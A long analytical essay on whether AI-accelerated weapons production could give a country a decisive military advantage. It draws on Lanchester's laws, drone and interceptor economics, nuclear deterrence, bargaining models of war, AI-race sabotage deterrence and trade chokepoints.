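Multiplying the first equation by a·A and the second by b·B makes the right-hand sides equal, so a·A² − b·B² stays the same throughout the battle. If this difference is positive, A still has aircraft when B has none. Fighting strength is therefore quality times the square of numbers, and a side outnumbered three to one needs nine times the quality to draw. Numbers are squared because the larger side has more aircraft shooting and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

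The law implies that a lead in production can become a much larger lead in fighting strength. In the earlier example, AI raised country A's lead over country B in missile output from 2:1 to 8:1. If the two countries were instead building drones that fight each other, the same change would raise A's advantage in fighting strength from 4:1 to 64:1, and B's drones would have to be 64 times as good as A's to match it.

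RAND's report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues, 2026) uses Lanchester's square law to argue for the advantage of larger numbers. In the report's main example, as described in ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, 300 excellent robotic fighters meet 950 simpler drones. Each fighter is nine times as good as a drone, so the fighters' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, while the drones' strength is 950², or 902,500. The drones win, with about 300 left.

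The figure of nine comes from the Me 262, the German jet that was roughly nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang in 1945. RAND suggests this is about the largest quality advantage anyone can expect against a sophisticated rival. A robotic fighter may be much cheaper than a crewed one, because it needs no cockpit or pilot training and can sit in storage for years, like a missile. RAND estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental American XQ-58. At equal cost, each J-20 would face 4.7 robots and would have to be 22 times as good as one of them.

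Yet in the Gulf War, Iraq lost nearly a hundred tanks for each one the coalition lost, even though it wasn't outnumbered. That ratio is far beyond RAND's limit of nine, but Iraq wasn't a sophisticated rival. Much of the disagreement between Aschenbrenner and RAND is about whether a great power a year or two behind in AI would be more like Iraq in 1991 or the United States in 1945, which had slower fighter planes but plenty of them. A year is a short time in a weapons programme, so the comparison with the United States seems better unless AI compresses decades of research.

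The square law also assumes that every unit can see and hit every enemy unit, that each force fights all at once, and that nobody hides, retreats or brings up reinforcements. If units fire blindly into an area or meet one at a time, Lanchester's linear law applies instead, and strength is quality times numbers rather than quality times numbers squared. The 300 fighters would then have a strength of 2,700 against the drones' 950, and would win easily. So RAND's conclusion depends on which law fits the battle.

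Evidence from real battles doesn't settle this question. In 1954 J. H. Engel showed that equations like Lanchester's closely matched American losses on Iwo Jima, but he had no daily record of Japanese losses to check them against. Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes (2004) had daily figures for both sides in the Second World War battles of Kursk and the Ardennes, and found that neither of Lanchester's laws fitted them particularly well or consistently better than the other. The square law is a good reason not to dismiss numerical advantage, but it isn't a reliable way to predict who would win a war.

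Missile attacks come in bursts, so Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, also draws on equations that the American naval officer Wayne Hughes devised for salvos. In simple form:

Ships lost = (accurate missiles fired − missiles intercepted) / hits needed to disable a ship

Suppose a fleet can stop 60 missiles and two hits disable a ship. An attack with 60 missiles would disable no ships, but if the attacker fired 100, 40 would get through and disable 20 ships. Making two-thirds more missiles would therefore greatly benefit a country that could already almost overwhelm its rival's defences, while a country far below that level might gain nothing.

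*Quality Has a Quality All Its Own*, a paper from the American defence think tank CSBA, defends the value of quality by pointing to "virtual attrition", the harm a weapon does by forcing the enemy to change its plans. For example, a long-range missile that keeps enemy tanker aircraft far from the battle shortens the reach of every fighter that needs their fuel, even if it never hits a tanker. Lanchester's equations count only what each side destroys, so they leave out this effect.

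### Cheap weapons against expensive ones

A country can also lose its advantage if it has to use expensive weapons to stop cheap ones. OPB's *Cheap drones are reshaping modern warfare* (2026) reports that in the 2026 war with Iran, the United States and its partners used interceptors costing millions of dollars against Shahed drones that cost Iran roughly $20,000 to $50,000 each. The latest Patriot interceptor costs $3.9 million (Small Wars Journal), as much as 78 to 195 of those drones. Phenomenal World (2026) warns that the usual Shahed prices rest on unscientific estimates, but even if a drone cost $200,000, the interceptor would still cost about twenty times as much.

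That comparison leaves out what the drone would have hit. Spending $3.9 million to save a radar worth a hundred times as much is sensible, as long as there are interceptors left for the next attack. The United States could also afford the bill. *Iran war has cost $38 billion, depleted two-thirds of US missile interceptors* (Oliverio, 2026) reports the Congressional Budget Office's estimate of the war's cost, about 2.5 per cent of the $1.5 trillion defence budget the administration wants for 2027. Losing two-thirds of US interceptors is a much bigger problem, which cheaper, faster production would help to solve.

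It also complicates one of Aschenbrenner's examples of what superior technology can do, an Iranian attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99 per cent. In 2026 most interception attempts again succeeded, but Iran launched so much that many of its weapons still got through, and the defenders' stocks of interceptors ran down. Aschenbrenner could reply that a country with robot factories wouldn't run out.

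In Ukraine, the advantage changed sides twice in 2026. Russia's older attack drone, the Geran-2, flies at 150 to 180 kilometres an hour. Ukraine learned to find it, partly by the sound of its engine, and to destroy it with small electric interceptor drones that use machine vision to steer themselves in the last stage of flight, according to Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no 'antidote' to Russia's new jet-powered drones* (2026). The operator only had to launch the interceptor towards its target. By May the interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones, according to *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026), and Russian attacks then declined.

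Russia responded with jet-powered drones, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July. Ukraine was stopping only 50 to 60 per cent of them. By early December it was stopping 77.4 per cent, by its military's own count, according to *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (Muchitsch, 2026). At that rate, about 340 of 1,500 drones would get through, instead of 600 to 750.

The new drones probably cost Russia several times as much as the old ones. *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save $25,000* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that shooting one down costs Ukraine between $2,000 and $4 million, depending on the weapon. No plausible improvement in a factory would cut costs two-thousandfold, but having the right weapon in time can. If AI helps a country design a new interceptor in two weeks and put it into production in a month, that could be worth more than a large fall in the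 cost of its existing missiles.

The software for such weapons doesn't have to come from the leading AI companies. According to *The LLM Mirage*, Ukraine's forces use models about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on processors roughly one-fourteenth as powerful as Nvidia's H200 chip. So a country can be months behind in AI research and still make accurate drones.

Cheap weapons don't always favour the poorer side, because a rich country can build them too. In *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, another RAND publication, Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) think that large numbers of cheap uncrewed weapons could help the United States deter or defeat a great power that has larger forces. That could work while the rival relies on expensive ships and aircraft. It would be much harder if the rival were China and it built cheap drones as well, because China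 already has most of the world's commercial drone industry.

### Biddle's objection

In *Military Power* (2004), the American political scientist Stephen Biddle argues that since about 1900, how armies use their forces has explained the results of battles better than how much equipment they have or how advanced it is. Modern firepower kills troops in the open, so armies that survive it spread out, use cover, coordinate infantry with artillery and tanks, and keep reserves well behind the front.

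In March 1918 the German army broke through British lines with few tanks, mainly because it had learned these methods. In Operation Goodwood in July 1944, the British attacked near Caen with more than a thousand tanks and huge numbers of bombers. The Germans had far less of almost everything but had prepared a deep defence, and the British lost hundreds of tanks without breaking through.

Biddle's explanation of the Gulf War also weakens Aschenbrenner's use of the war as evidence. Iraqi crews often piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them in, which gave away their positions, and some units posted no lookouts. American marines with older tanks and poorer sights also had very low losses. In Biddle's view, the result was so one-sided because better technology let a skilled army exploit an unskilled one's mistakes. A more skilled army with Iraq's equipment would probably still have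 been defeated, but with much heavier coalition losses.

Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, applies similar reasoning to AI. A very intelligent AI could find how to break through a well-prepared defence with the fewest losses, but those losses might still be extremely heavy. Opponents also learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect strategist would lose some of the time. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 depended on a gamble that could have ended with the German army surrounded. AI might have identified the same plan, but it would still have been risky.

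One reply is that Biddle's theory is compatible with AI improving how forces are used. If AI can train soldiers faster and give every platoon leader good advice, it could supply the skill that Biddle considers so important. China's armed forces might gain most from this, because they have no recent combat experience. Another reply is that cheap drones now watch the battlefield constantly, which makes it harder to use cover. This may be the biggest change since Biddle's book, although armies in Ukraine have mostly responded by spreading out and digging in further, as Biddle's theory would predict.

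AI can also help forces hide. RAND imagines "fog-of-war machines", software that directs decoys, sends fake radio traffic and moves real forces when no satellite is overhead. The report also points out that combining data from many sensors is one of a class of problems that no known method always solves quickly. But a method that is too slow in the worst cases can still work well in most, so this is a weaker argument than RAND's simpler point that even a superintelligent AI can't analyse information its sensors never collected.

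Weisiger's argument also implies that production matters more than Weisiger emphasises. A war between advanced armies would quickly destroy even the best AI-controlled machines, so an army could use them only as fast as its factories replaced them. A country that could replace its losses four times as fast as its enemy would have a great advantage. But Weisiger expects AI to make well-supplied defences even harder to attack. If so, a lead in production would help a country more in defending its own territory than in conquering anyone else's.

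### Distance and stockpiles

Producing more weapons helps a country only if it can get them to the battle. Before the Gulf War, the coalition spent more than five months moving its forces into the region, and Iraq did almost nothing to stop it. In a war over Taiwan, China would be fighting less than 200 kilometres from its coast, while American factories are more than 10,000 kilometres away. If country A builds 40,000 drones and country B builds 5,000, but only one in eight of A's drones reaches the battle while all of B's do, each side has 5,000 drones there. A could store weapons nearby before the war or build ones with a longer range, but B's missiles might destroy the stores, and longer range usually makes a weapon more expensive.

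A country also enters a war with only the weapons it already has. The United States used more than 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles in the 39 days of the first campaign against Iran, but has recently been making fewer than 200 a year, according to *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, Cancian and Park's analysis for the think tank CSIS. Factories make about 650 of the latest Patriot interceptors a year and half go to allies, so at that rate replacing the 1,060 to 1,430 used in the campaign would take three to four years. Cancian and Park conclude that the problem is now time rather than money, and that low stocks will leave the United States more vulnerable in the western Pacific for several years.

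Signing a contract for the JASSM, a cruise missile, takes about six months from the start of the budget year. Delivering the first missile takes another 36 months, and delivering the rest takes 11 more. If AI halved the 36 months, the first missile would still arrive two years after the start of the budget year, far too late for a war like the first campaign against Iran. But some of this delay exists only because past orders were small and the factories now have a backlog. A country that had led in production for five years before a war would already have large stockpiles, and one that fought for years, as Russia and Ukraine have, would also benefit from its factories' output during the war.

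### Nuclear weapons

A nuclear-armed country that is losing a conventional war can threaten to destroy its enemy's cities. Weisiger thinks this threat would protect the country even from a rival with AGI. As long as nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find, and easier to launch than to stop, a rational leader would almost never try to destroy a rival's entire arsenal, because a single surviving weapon could do intolerable damage.

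Suppose country A attacks country B's nuclear forces and destroys all but 50 warheads, and A's defences have a 99 per cent chance of stopping each of these. The chance of stopping all 50 is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent, so A has about a 39 per cent chance of losing at least one city. An American president would probably not accept that risk to win a dispute over trade or an island.

Aschenbrenner's answer is to build far more interceptors. Suppose each has a 90 per cent chance of hitting, and A fires four at every warhead. If their failures are independent, the chance of all four missing is one in 10,000, and the risk that any of the 50 warheads gets through falls to about 0.5 per cent. If interception worked like this, mass production could undermine nuclear deterrence. But a decoy that fools one interceptor will probably fool the other three, and a flaw in their shared software could make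 them all fail together. B could also build more warheads, or deliver some by routes the interceptors don't cover, such as underwater drones. A couldn't be sure its defences would work until it had started a nuclear war.

Weisiger assumes that nuclear weapons will stay easier to hide than to find, but Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would change this. If A's technology were decades ahead, we could infer little from today's experience with submarines. If A were a year ahead at an ordinary pace of progress, B could use slightly older AI to hide its submarines better, and A would have little reason to be confident of finding them. This part of Aschenbrenner's case therefore depends much more on AI research accelerating than on cheap production.

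Hacking might be another way to disarm a rival. Weisiger notes that AI has no reliable way to break into computers that are not connected to outside networks. Such computers have been breached before, when the Stuxnet program reached Iran's nuclear centrifuges on portable drives. RAND thinks AI may eventually favour defenders by helping programmers remove flaws from software before anyone uses it.

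A might also benefit without attacking. If B's leaders doubted that enough of their weapons would survive an attack, they might give way in a crisis. But A's leaders would also have doubts, and each side would be guessing about technology the other kept secret.

### Winning a regional war and dominating a nuclear rival

A lead in production would be most useful against a country without nuclear weapons. It could let the leading country win a conventional war quickly, as in the 1991 Gulf War, and replace its losses if the war went on. Even then, that country might not achieve its aims. Weisiger points out that a lack of military power was not why the United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq. *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026), an opinion essay by a defence analyst, says that American forces used AI to help them hit about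 500 targets a day in the opening weeks of the war with Iran, but judges that the air campaign failed. Cheaper machines might make a long occupation less costly, and so easier for voters to accept, but they wouldn't make the occupied population more willing to cooperate.

Nuclear weapons don't prevent every war between nuclear rivals over a third country, as Weisiger acknowledges, because neither side may think the stakes are worth a nuclear exchange. If the fighting stayed conventional and lasted long enough, the side with more drones and missiles could well win. A country that could win such wars repeatedly might take over its rival's sphere of influence without threatening the rival's own territory. That would be a very large advantage, although it falls short of Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage.

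The distinction between a regional war and one that threatens a country's core interests is least clear in Taiwan, where it matters most. China considers Taiwan part of its own territory, so it might see a war there as a threat to one of its core interests even if the United States saw the war as regional. An American lead in conventional weapons could then make China rely more on nuclear threats, and American leaders would have to decide how far to believe them.

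## Would the prospect of such a lead make conflict more likely?

A lead in weapons production could make war more likely even if it never brought dominance. The country about to fall behind might decide to fight while it still had a good chance of winning, or to sabotage the leader's AI before the factories could use it. Japan made a similar choice in 1941, when it attacked the United States before most of the new American arms factories were ready. But countries also overtake one another without a war, and long before modern AI, political scientists were trying to explain why some of these shifts lead to war and others don't.

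### The security dilemma

In 1978 the American political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure and prompt them to respond. Suppose country A automates its missile plants only to replace old missiles more cheaply. Country B sees that A could soon make four times as many missiles, but can't tell whether it will. If B then expands its own plants, A has reason to suspect that B is preparing an attack. Both countries end up poorer and no safer, although neither wanted a war.

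Jervis thought the security dilemma was worst when attackers have the advantage and states can't tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. AI makes the two harder to tell apart, because software that designs interceptors can also design missiles that hit cities.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Kreps, Brundage and colleagues disagree about how AI would affect the dilemma. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger comes from not knowing what a rival can do. A government can count missiles, but progress in AI is hidden in code, data and private computer clusters. She would therefore prefer fast development that rivals can observe to a long period of secrecy. She also hopes that AI could help leaders predict how others will react in a crisis. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because companies and governments neglect safety and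 security when they rush.

Kreps's proposal depends on rivals being open with each other, and she acknowledges that a state that reveals its progress could lose out to one that doesn't. A fast race without that openness would have the disadvantages they both fear.

### Why a rising country can't promise restraint

Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), points out that war is wasteful, so both sides should prefer a deal that reflects their chances of winning and spares them the losses of fighting. One reason they may fail to reach it is that each side knows its own strength better than the other does and has an incentive to hide or exaggerate it. The other is the commitment problem, which better information wouldn't solve: no higher authority can make them keep the deal.

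*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies both explanations to the period before superintelligence and treats the commitment problem as the more serious. A country that expects to become much stronger can promise not to exploit its strength, but it will have good reason to break that promise later.

A simple model shows when this leads to war. Suppose A and B divide a prize worth 1 each year, such as influence over a region that lies between them. B would win a war with probability p this year, but only p − x from next year, because A is getting stronger. The winner would receive the whole prize every year from then on, and fighting would reduce B's payoff by c. Both value next year's prize at d times this year's, so receiving the whole prize every year is worth 1 + d + d² + …, or 1/(1 − d).

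If B fights now, it can expect:

p/(1 − d) − c

If B waits, the most A can give it this year is the whole prize, which is worth 1. From next year A only has to offer B as much as B could expect from fighting then, which is (p − x)/(1 − d) − c. Next year's value counts d times as much today, so the best B can hope for from waiting is:

1 + d[(p − x)/(1 − d) − c]

B fights now if the first amount is larger than the second. Collecting the terms gives:

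p + dx/(1 − d) − (1 − d)c > 1

Suppose d is 0.9 and one year's prize is worth 1, so holding the prize for ever is worth 10. B has an even chance of winning today, and a war would cost it one year's prize, so fighting now is worth 5 − 1, or 4. If B's chance will drop to 40 per cent next year, fighting then will be worth 3, or 2.7 today. Even if B gets all of this year's prize while it waits, waiting is worth only 3.7, so B fights now. If its chance will drop only to 45 per cent, waiting is worth up to 4.15 and B waits. B fights now if its chance will fall by more than about 6.7 percentage points.

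If the two countries split the prize equally for ever, each would get 5, more than either can expect from a war. B still fights because nothing will make A keep to an equal split once A is stronger.

The seven-point threshold assumes that A will later drive the hardest bargain it can. Powell (2006) assumes instead that A can promise B anything up to the point where A would rather fight. If a war costs both sides the same, the condition then becomes p + dx/(1 − d) − (1 + d)c > 1. With the same numbers, B fights only if its chance of winning will fall by more than 27 points.

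| Cost of war to each side, in years of the prize | Fall in B's chance that leads to war if A later offers the minimum | Fall that leads to war if A later offers all it credibly can |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 points | 16 points |
| 1 | 7 points | 27 points |
| 2 | 8 points | 48 points |
| 3 | 9 points | No fall is large enough |
| 4 | No fall is large enough | No fall is large enough |

In the middle column, a higher cost of war hardly deters B until the cost becomes very high, because it also weakens B's threat to fight next year, so A can offer B less. The results depend so much on what A would do later that seven points is not a reliable estimate for real countries.

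The speed of the change matters more than its size. If B's chance fell from 50 to 30 per cent in one year, B would fight under the harsher assumption. If it fell by two points a year for ten years, B would never fight, because each year A could give B enough to make waiting worthwhile. In this model, a production lead that takes a decade to build is therefore much less dangerous than an intelligence explosion.

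Fearon shows that a large advantage from striking first causes a similar problem. He compares the two sides to gunslingers who each prefer peace to a shoot-out, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Peace becomes unstable if attacking first, rather than second, raises a side's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, measured as shares of the prize. If A wins 70 per cent of the time when it strikes first and 30 per cent when B does, the gap is 40 points, so peace is unstable if the combined costs are below 40 per cent of the prize. AI could widen the gap by helping a country hide malicious software in its rival's command systems, because the country would have to use the software before the rival found it.

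### What the model leaves out

In the model, B knows exactly how far its chances will fall, but a real government would have to guess and could be wrong in either direction. B also can't respond by arming, finding allies or copying A's technology, all of which would make the fall smaller. If B were only a few months behind in AI and adopted it quickly, it might have no reason to fight.

The model also treats the losses from war as fixed, but a war between nuclear powers could destroy far more than the prize was worth. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to change this, so the outcome of a crisis between nuclear powers would still depend on who is willing to run a greater risk of nuclear war as well as on who has more weapons. Fearon thinks AI's most important military effect may be to make one country's defence industrial base far more efficient than anyone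 else's. But even that wouldn't let the country take over North Korea, which has a tiny economy but has nuclear weapons.

This is a good reason to expect nuclear powers to tolerate a rival's lead in production. It is a weaker reason where they might fight a limited war over somebody else's territory, because such a war could do them little enough damage for the commitment problem to matter. Leaders could also attack because they wrongly believe that a rival will soon be able to disarm them. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who wrote another essay in the collection, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AI.

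The model's most important omission may be B's options short of war, such as sabotage. In the first version of the model, each percentage point that B avoids losing is worth 0.09 of a year's prize. Preventing a five-point fall, which is too small to start a war, is therefore worth 0.45 of a year's prize. If B could stop A's progress by sabotage for less than that, and A wouldn't retaliate, B would have good reason to try.

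### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because each could destroy the other in return.

Suppose the United States began an all-out effort to build superintelligence. If it succeeded and kept control, China would be at its mercy. If it lost control, China would be in danger too. So China would try to disable the project, and the United States would do the same to a Chinese one. If both governments understand this, neither has much reason to start.

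The attacks could increase in severity:

1. Spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. Secret sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants.
4. Missile strikes on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is easy enough for this kind of deterrence to exist already. Burying a large data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and could bring the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and the project would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. They want governments to make the threat of sabotage safer by agreeing what each step of escalation means, putting data centres far from cities, and allowing inspections so that nobody attacks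 an ordinary commercial service by mistake.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in one important respect. A nuclear power retaliates after an attack it can hardly miss, but a state sabotaging a rival's AI project has to act before superintelligence exists, based on its judgement of what the project will become. If it acts too early, it may start a conflict over a harmless project, and if it waits for proof, it may be too late.

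Mueller's essay explains why threats of retaliation might not prevent sabotage either. A country could deny a cyberattack or disguise it as an accident. Damaging the attacker's AI in return might not deter a country that is losing the race, because it would gladly see both sides' projects damaged. A threat of harsher retaliation might not be credible, since carrying it out could lead to a much larger war. Critics, including the forecaster Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney in their 2025 article *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, have also doubted that sabotage would work at all.

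Sabotage may still delay a project, and the fear of it could make a government hesitate. But sabotage would work much less well against a lead in weapons production. Training a new model may depend on a few very large data centres, but thousands of suppliers could be using an existing model. To stop them, B would have to attack much of A's industry, which would look like the start of a war.

### A race that defeats itself

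*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that people who want the United States to race to build superintelligence should, on their own assumptions, expect the race to be disastrous. These advocates assume that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. The paper doesn't try to show that either assumption is true.

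If China's government understands that an American success would leave it defenceless, it has a strong reason to attack the project first. It would lack that reason if it didn't understand what was at stake, but then the United States would have no Chinese competitor to race against. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but China would probably notice the electricity use, the construction and the movements of researchers. China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no time for safety. Chinese spies could erase the American lead by stealing the project's results, but stopping them would give China more reason to attack.

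A country that avoided war would still have to control an AI able to defeat every army in the world. AI could give such a large advantage only if it improved very quickly, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. If the United States kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over the rest of the country. Katzke and Futerman think this would endanger the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

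They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as it expects the other to do so. Their illustration uses these payoffs:

| | The other country holds back | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| A country that holds back gets | 10 | 0 |
| A country that races gets | 2 | 1 |

If q is the chance that the other country holds back, holding back is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), which equals q + 1. Holding back is better when q is above one-ninth, so inspections wouldn't need to be perfect.

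The conclusion depends on the value of 2 assigned to racing when the other country doesn't. If that value were 9, q would have to be above one-half. If it were 12, racing would be better whatever the other country did, and the two would be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if neither had raced. Someone who thinks the United States could win safely and would use its power well will put the value above 10. Katzke and Futerman's three dangers are reasons to put it much lower, but don't provide a way to measure it.

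They also give an example in which a rational country races despite the danger. Suppose American leaders think there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, but a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider both outcomes equally bad, they will go ahead. To change that decision, an agreement would have to lower their estimate of the chance that China will build it.

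Such an agreement would do little to limit the use of AI in weapons factories. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary AI by its huge data centres, but they think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. The same AI may help to make both missiles and cars, and an inspector who learned enough to tell the two uses apart would also learn military and commercial secrets. Their argument also concerns a sudden leap in power, and they accept that other countries could probably keep up if AI spread gradually through the economy.

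### Could a rival see a lead coming?

Sabotage can deter only if each side can recognise a dangerous project in time. Hendrycks and colleagues expect spying to be easy. They say an unknown flaw in the iPhone or the messaging program Slack would be enough to spy on most AI companies. Governments can also see large data centres from space.

A satellite image of a data centre doesn't show how good the models inside are. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it would win a war.

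Countries have made such mistakes about simpler technologies. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance of winning. According to Fearon, Japan had much better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved. It couldn't simply tell the Russians, because they would have had no reason to believe it, and revealing its war plans would have made the plans less likely to work. A country leading in AI would face the same difficulty, because to prove that it had an extraordinary weapon, it might have to reveal enough for its rival to copy or counter it.

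False alarms could be as dangerous as surprises. Suppose country A has a 5 per cent chance in any year of being close to a breakthrough that would give it a dangerous lead. Country B's spies detect 80 per cent of real cases, but also raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the years when A is not close to one. Only about 30 per cent of their warnings would be correct (0.04 out of 0.135), so if B attacked after every warning, about seven attacks in ten would be mistakes. Probably the best argument for inspections is that they could reduce false alarms.

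B could assess a lead in production more easily. New missile plants take years to build, and suppliers have to hire workers and order materials, so B would usually have time to check its estimates before A had many more missiles. If robots could build factories in months, B would have less warning. The commitment problem would also get worse, because B's chance of winning would fall faster.

### The triple risk

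Rendall and colleagues, two of whom also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, argued in an October 2026 paper that a country racing to superintelligence might lose the race, start a war or lose control of the AI. They think the first two risks are familiar from earlier arms races, but losing control could be far worse. If governments believe that falling behind would be catastrophic, they will accept more risk of losing control and spend less time on safety.

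The paper is cautious about predicting preventive war, in which a country attacks to stop its rival from becoming stronger. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. They may also doubt that they could destroy a rival's AI programme, and it is hard to imagine either the United States or China risking nuclear war over an activity that seems harmless. But the United States ran that risk in the Cuban missile crisis, and either country might do so again if it could see that its rival's AI was improving itself very quickly. Mueller suggests that, rather than attack, China might be content to let Americans build the first AGI, steal what it could, and then put the technology to use faster.

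Rendall and colleagues' most disputed claim is that China doesn't appear to be racing to build superintelligence. They find little sign of a race in China's public statements and actions, and argue that American politicians and companies have created most of the talk of one. If so, the United States could provoke the race it fears. They recommend that the United States share research on keeping AI under control, as it told the Soviet Union during the Cold War about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

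A country trying to surprise its rival with superintelligence would avoid announcing its plans. The paper cites an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. China's public behaviour is still useful evidence of its aims, because a large secret programme would need scarce chips. But even if no Chinese laboratory were trying to build anything smarter than a person, China could compete hard, and its enormous investment in robots and factories could alarm American planners.

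### Is competition already more intense?

American officials talk as though they are in a race. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. In 2026 President Trump said that whoever wins AI wins. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 describes military AI as a race in which speed wins. It orders the department to make the newest models available within 30 days of their public release, and says that moving too slowly is a greater risk than using imperfectly aligned AI. One of its projects is meant to turn intelligence about an enemy into new weapons in hours rather than years.

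This is close to what Rendall and colleagues fear, although a strategy shows what officials want, not what the armed forces have done. The government has also acted in ways that don't fit an all-out race, repeatedly loosening its limits on chip sales to China and allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chip there under certain conditions.

For years, Chinese officials have expected AI to change warfare. China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent" warfare was on the horizon, more than three years before ChatGPT appeared. This suggests that China's military interest in AI is serious, but not a sudden reaction to later American progress.

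The two governments have also started to talk. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should always stay under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement released after the talks mentioned such an agreement.

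An incident channel could help in the situation Kreps worries about, where an AI system fails and each side suspects an attack. It would do much less to solve the commitment problem, because neither country has agreed to limit its AI, its factories or its weapons. The talks strongly suggest that both governments see a danger in misunderstanding each other, but they are only weak evidence that the two countries are competing less.

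### AI or an older rivalry?

China's official defence budget grew by between 6.6 and 7.5 per cent in every year from 2019 to 2025, with no clear change after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. If AI were the main reason for the military build-up, the budget should have grown faster once the abilities of the new models became obvious. Official figures leave out some military spending, though, so a shift towards AI might not show up in them. China's stock of nuclear warheads grew much faster than the budget, from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024 by the Pentagon's estimates, but that expansion began before the current AI boom.

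The sales of large arms companies follow a similar pattern. In 2025 they grew fastest in Russia, Japan and South Korea, none of which leads in AI. Russia's invasion of Ukraine and fear of more powerful neighbours explain that growth better than AI does. The United States may soon spend much more, but it would need to replace the interceptors it used against Iran with or without AI.

AI has more clearly affected how the two countries compete than how much they spend on defence. It has made advanced chips a central issue between them, given officials a reason to put speed before safety, and created new targets for spies. These changes could make a crisis more dangerous even if they don't show up in defence budgets.

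The older rivalry also determines whether a lead in AI seems threatening. Japan's dominance in memory chips alarmed Washington in the 1980s, but nobody expected a war over it, because the two countries were allies. Without the dispute between the United States and China over Taiwan, faster American missile production would give Chinese leaders much less reason to consider a war. While the dispute lasts, even a modest lead could affect whether they think waiting would help them.

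## How does the contest change trade?

A government that fears a rival's lead in AI can block exports that the rival needs, which is much less dangerous than sabotage or war. The United States has done this with advanced chips and China with rare earths. The country that imposes such controls loses some sales and gives the rival a strong reason to make the product itself.

### Trade as a source of power

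In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways trade gives a country power. The first is the supply effect: imports can provide goods the country needs for war. The second is the influence effect: a partner that depends on the trade has reason to fear losing it. This influence is greatest when the partner gains a lot from the trade and would struggle to replace it. In 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's trade, while Bulgaria accounted for little more than 1 per cent of Germany's, so ending the trade would have badly hurt only Bulgaria. Germany had encouraged this dependence by paying more than world prices for Balkan crops.

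Economists mostly ignored the book when it came out, according to Eichengreen, but it is now influential. Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) describes how the economists David Yang and Ernest Liu tried to measure the pressure each country could apply by threatening to disrupt trade. They found that China has an outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest.

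The United States has another kind of power because it controls the hubs of international networks. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, describe two ways to use a hub. A state can collect information from everything that passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut a rival off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). To do either, the state needs legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that let it use that authority. With its allies, the United States can do both through the messaging network that banks use to arrange transfers. It can also spy on much of the world's internet traffic, but it lacks the domestic institutions to cut other countries off from the internet.

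The supply chain for advanced chips has several such hubs. Nvidia designs most of the best AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC needs machines from ASML. American law also covers many chips that foreign companies make with American technology, so Washington can block sales of those chips between two other countries.

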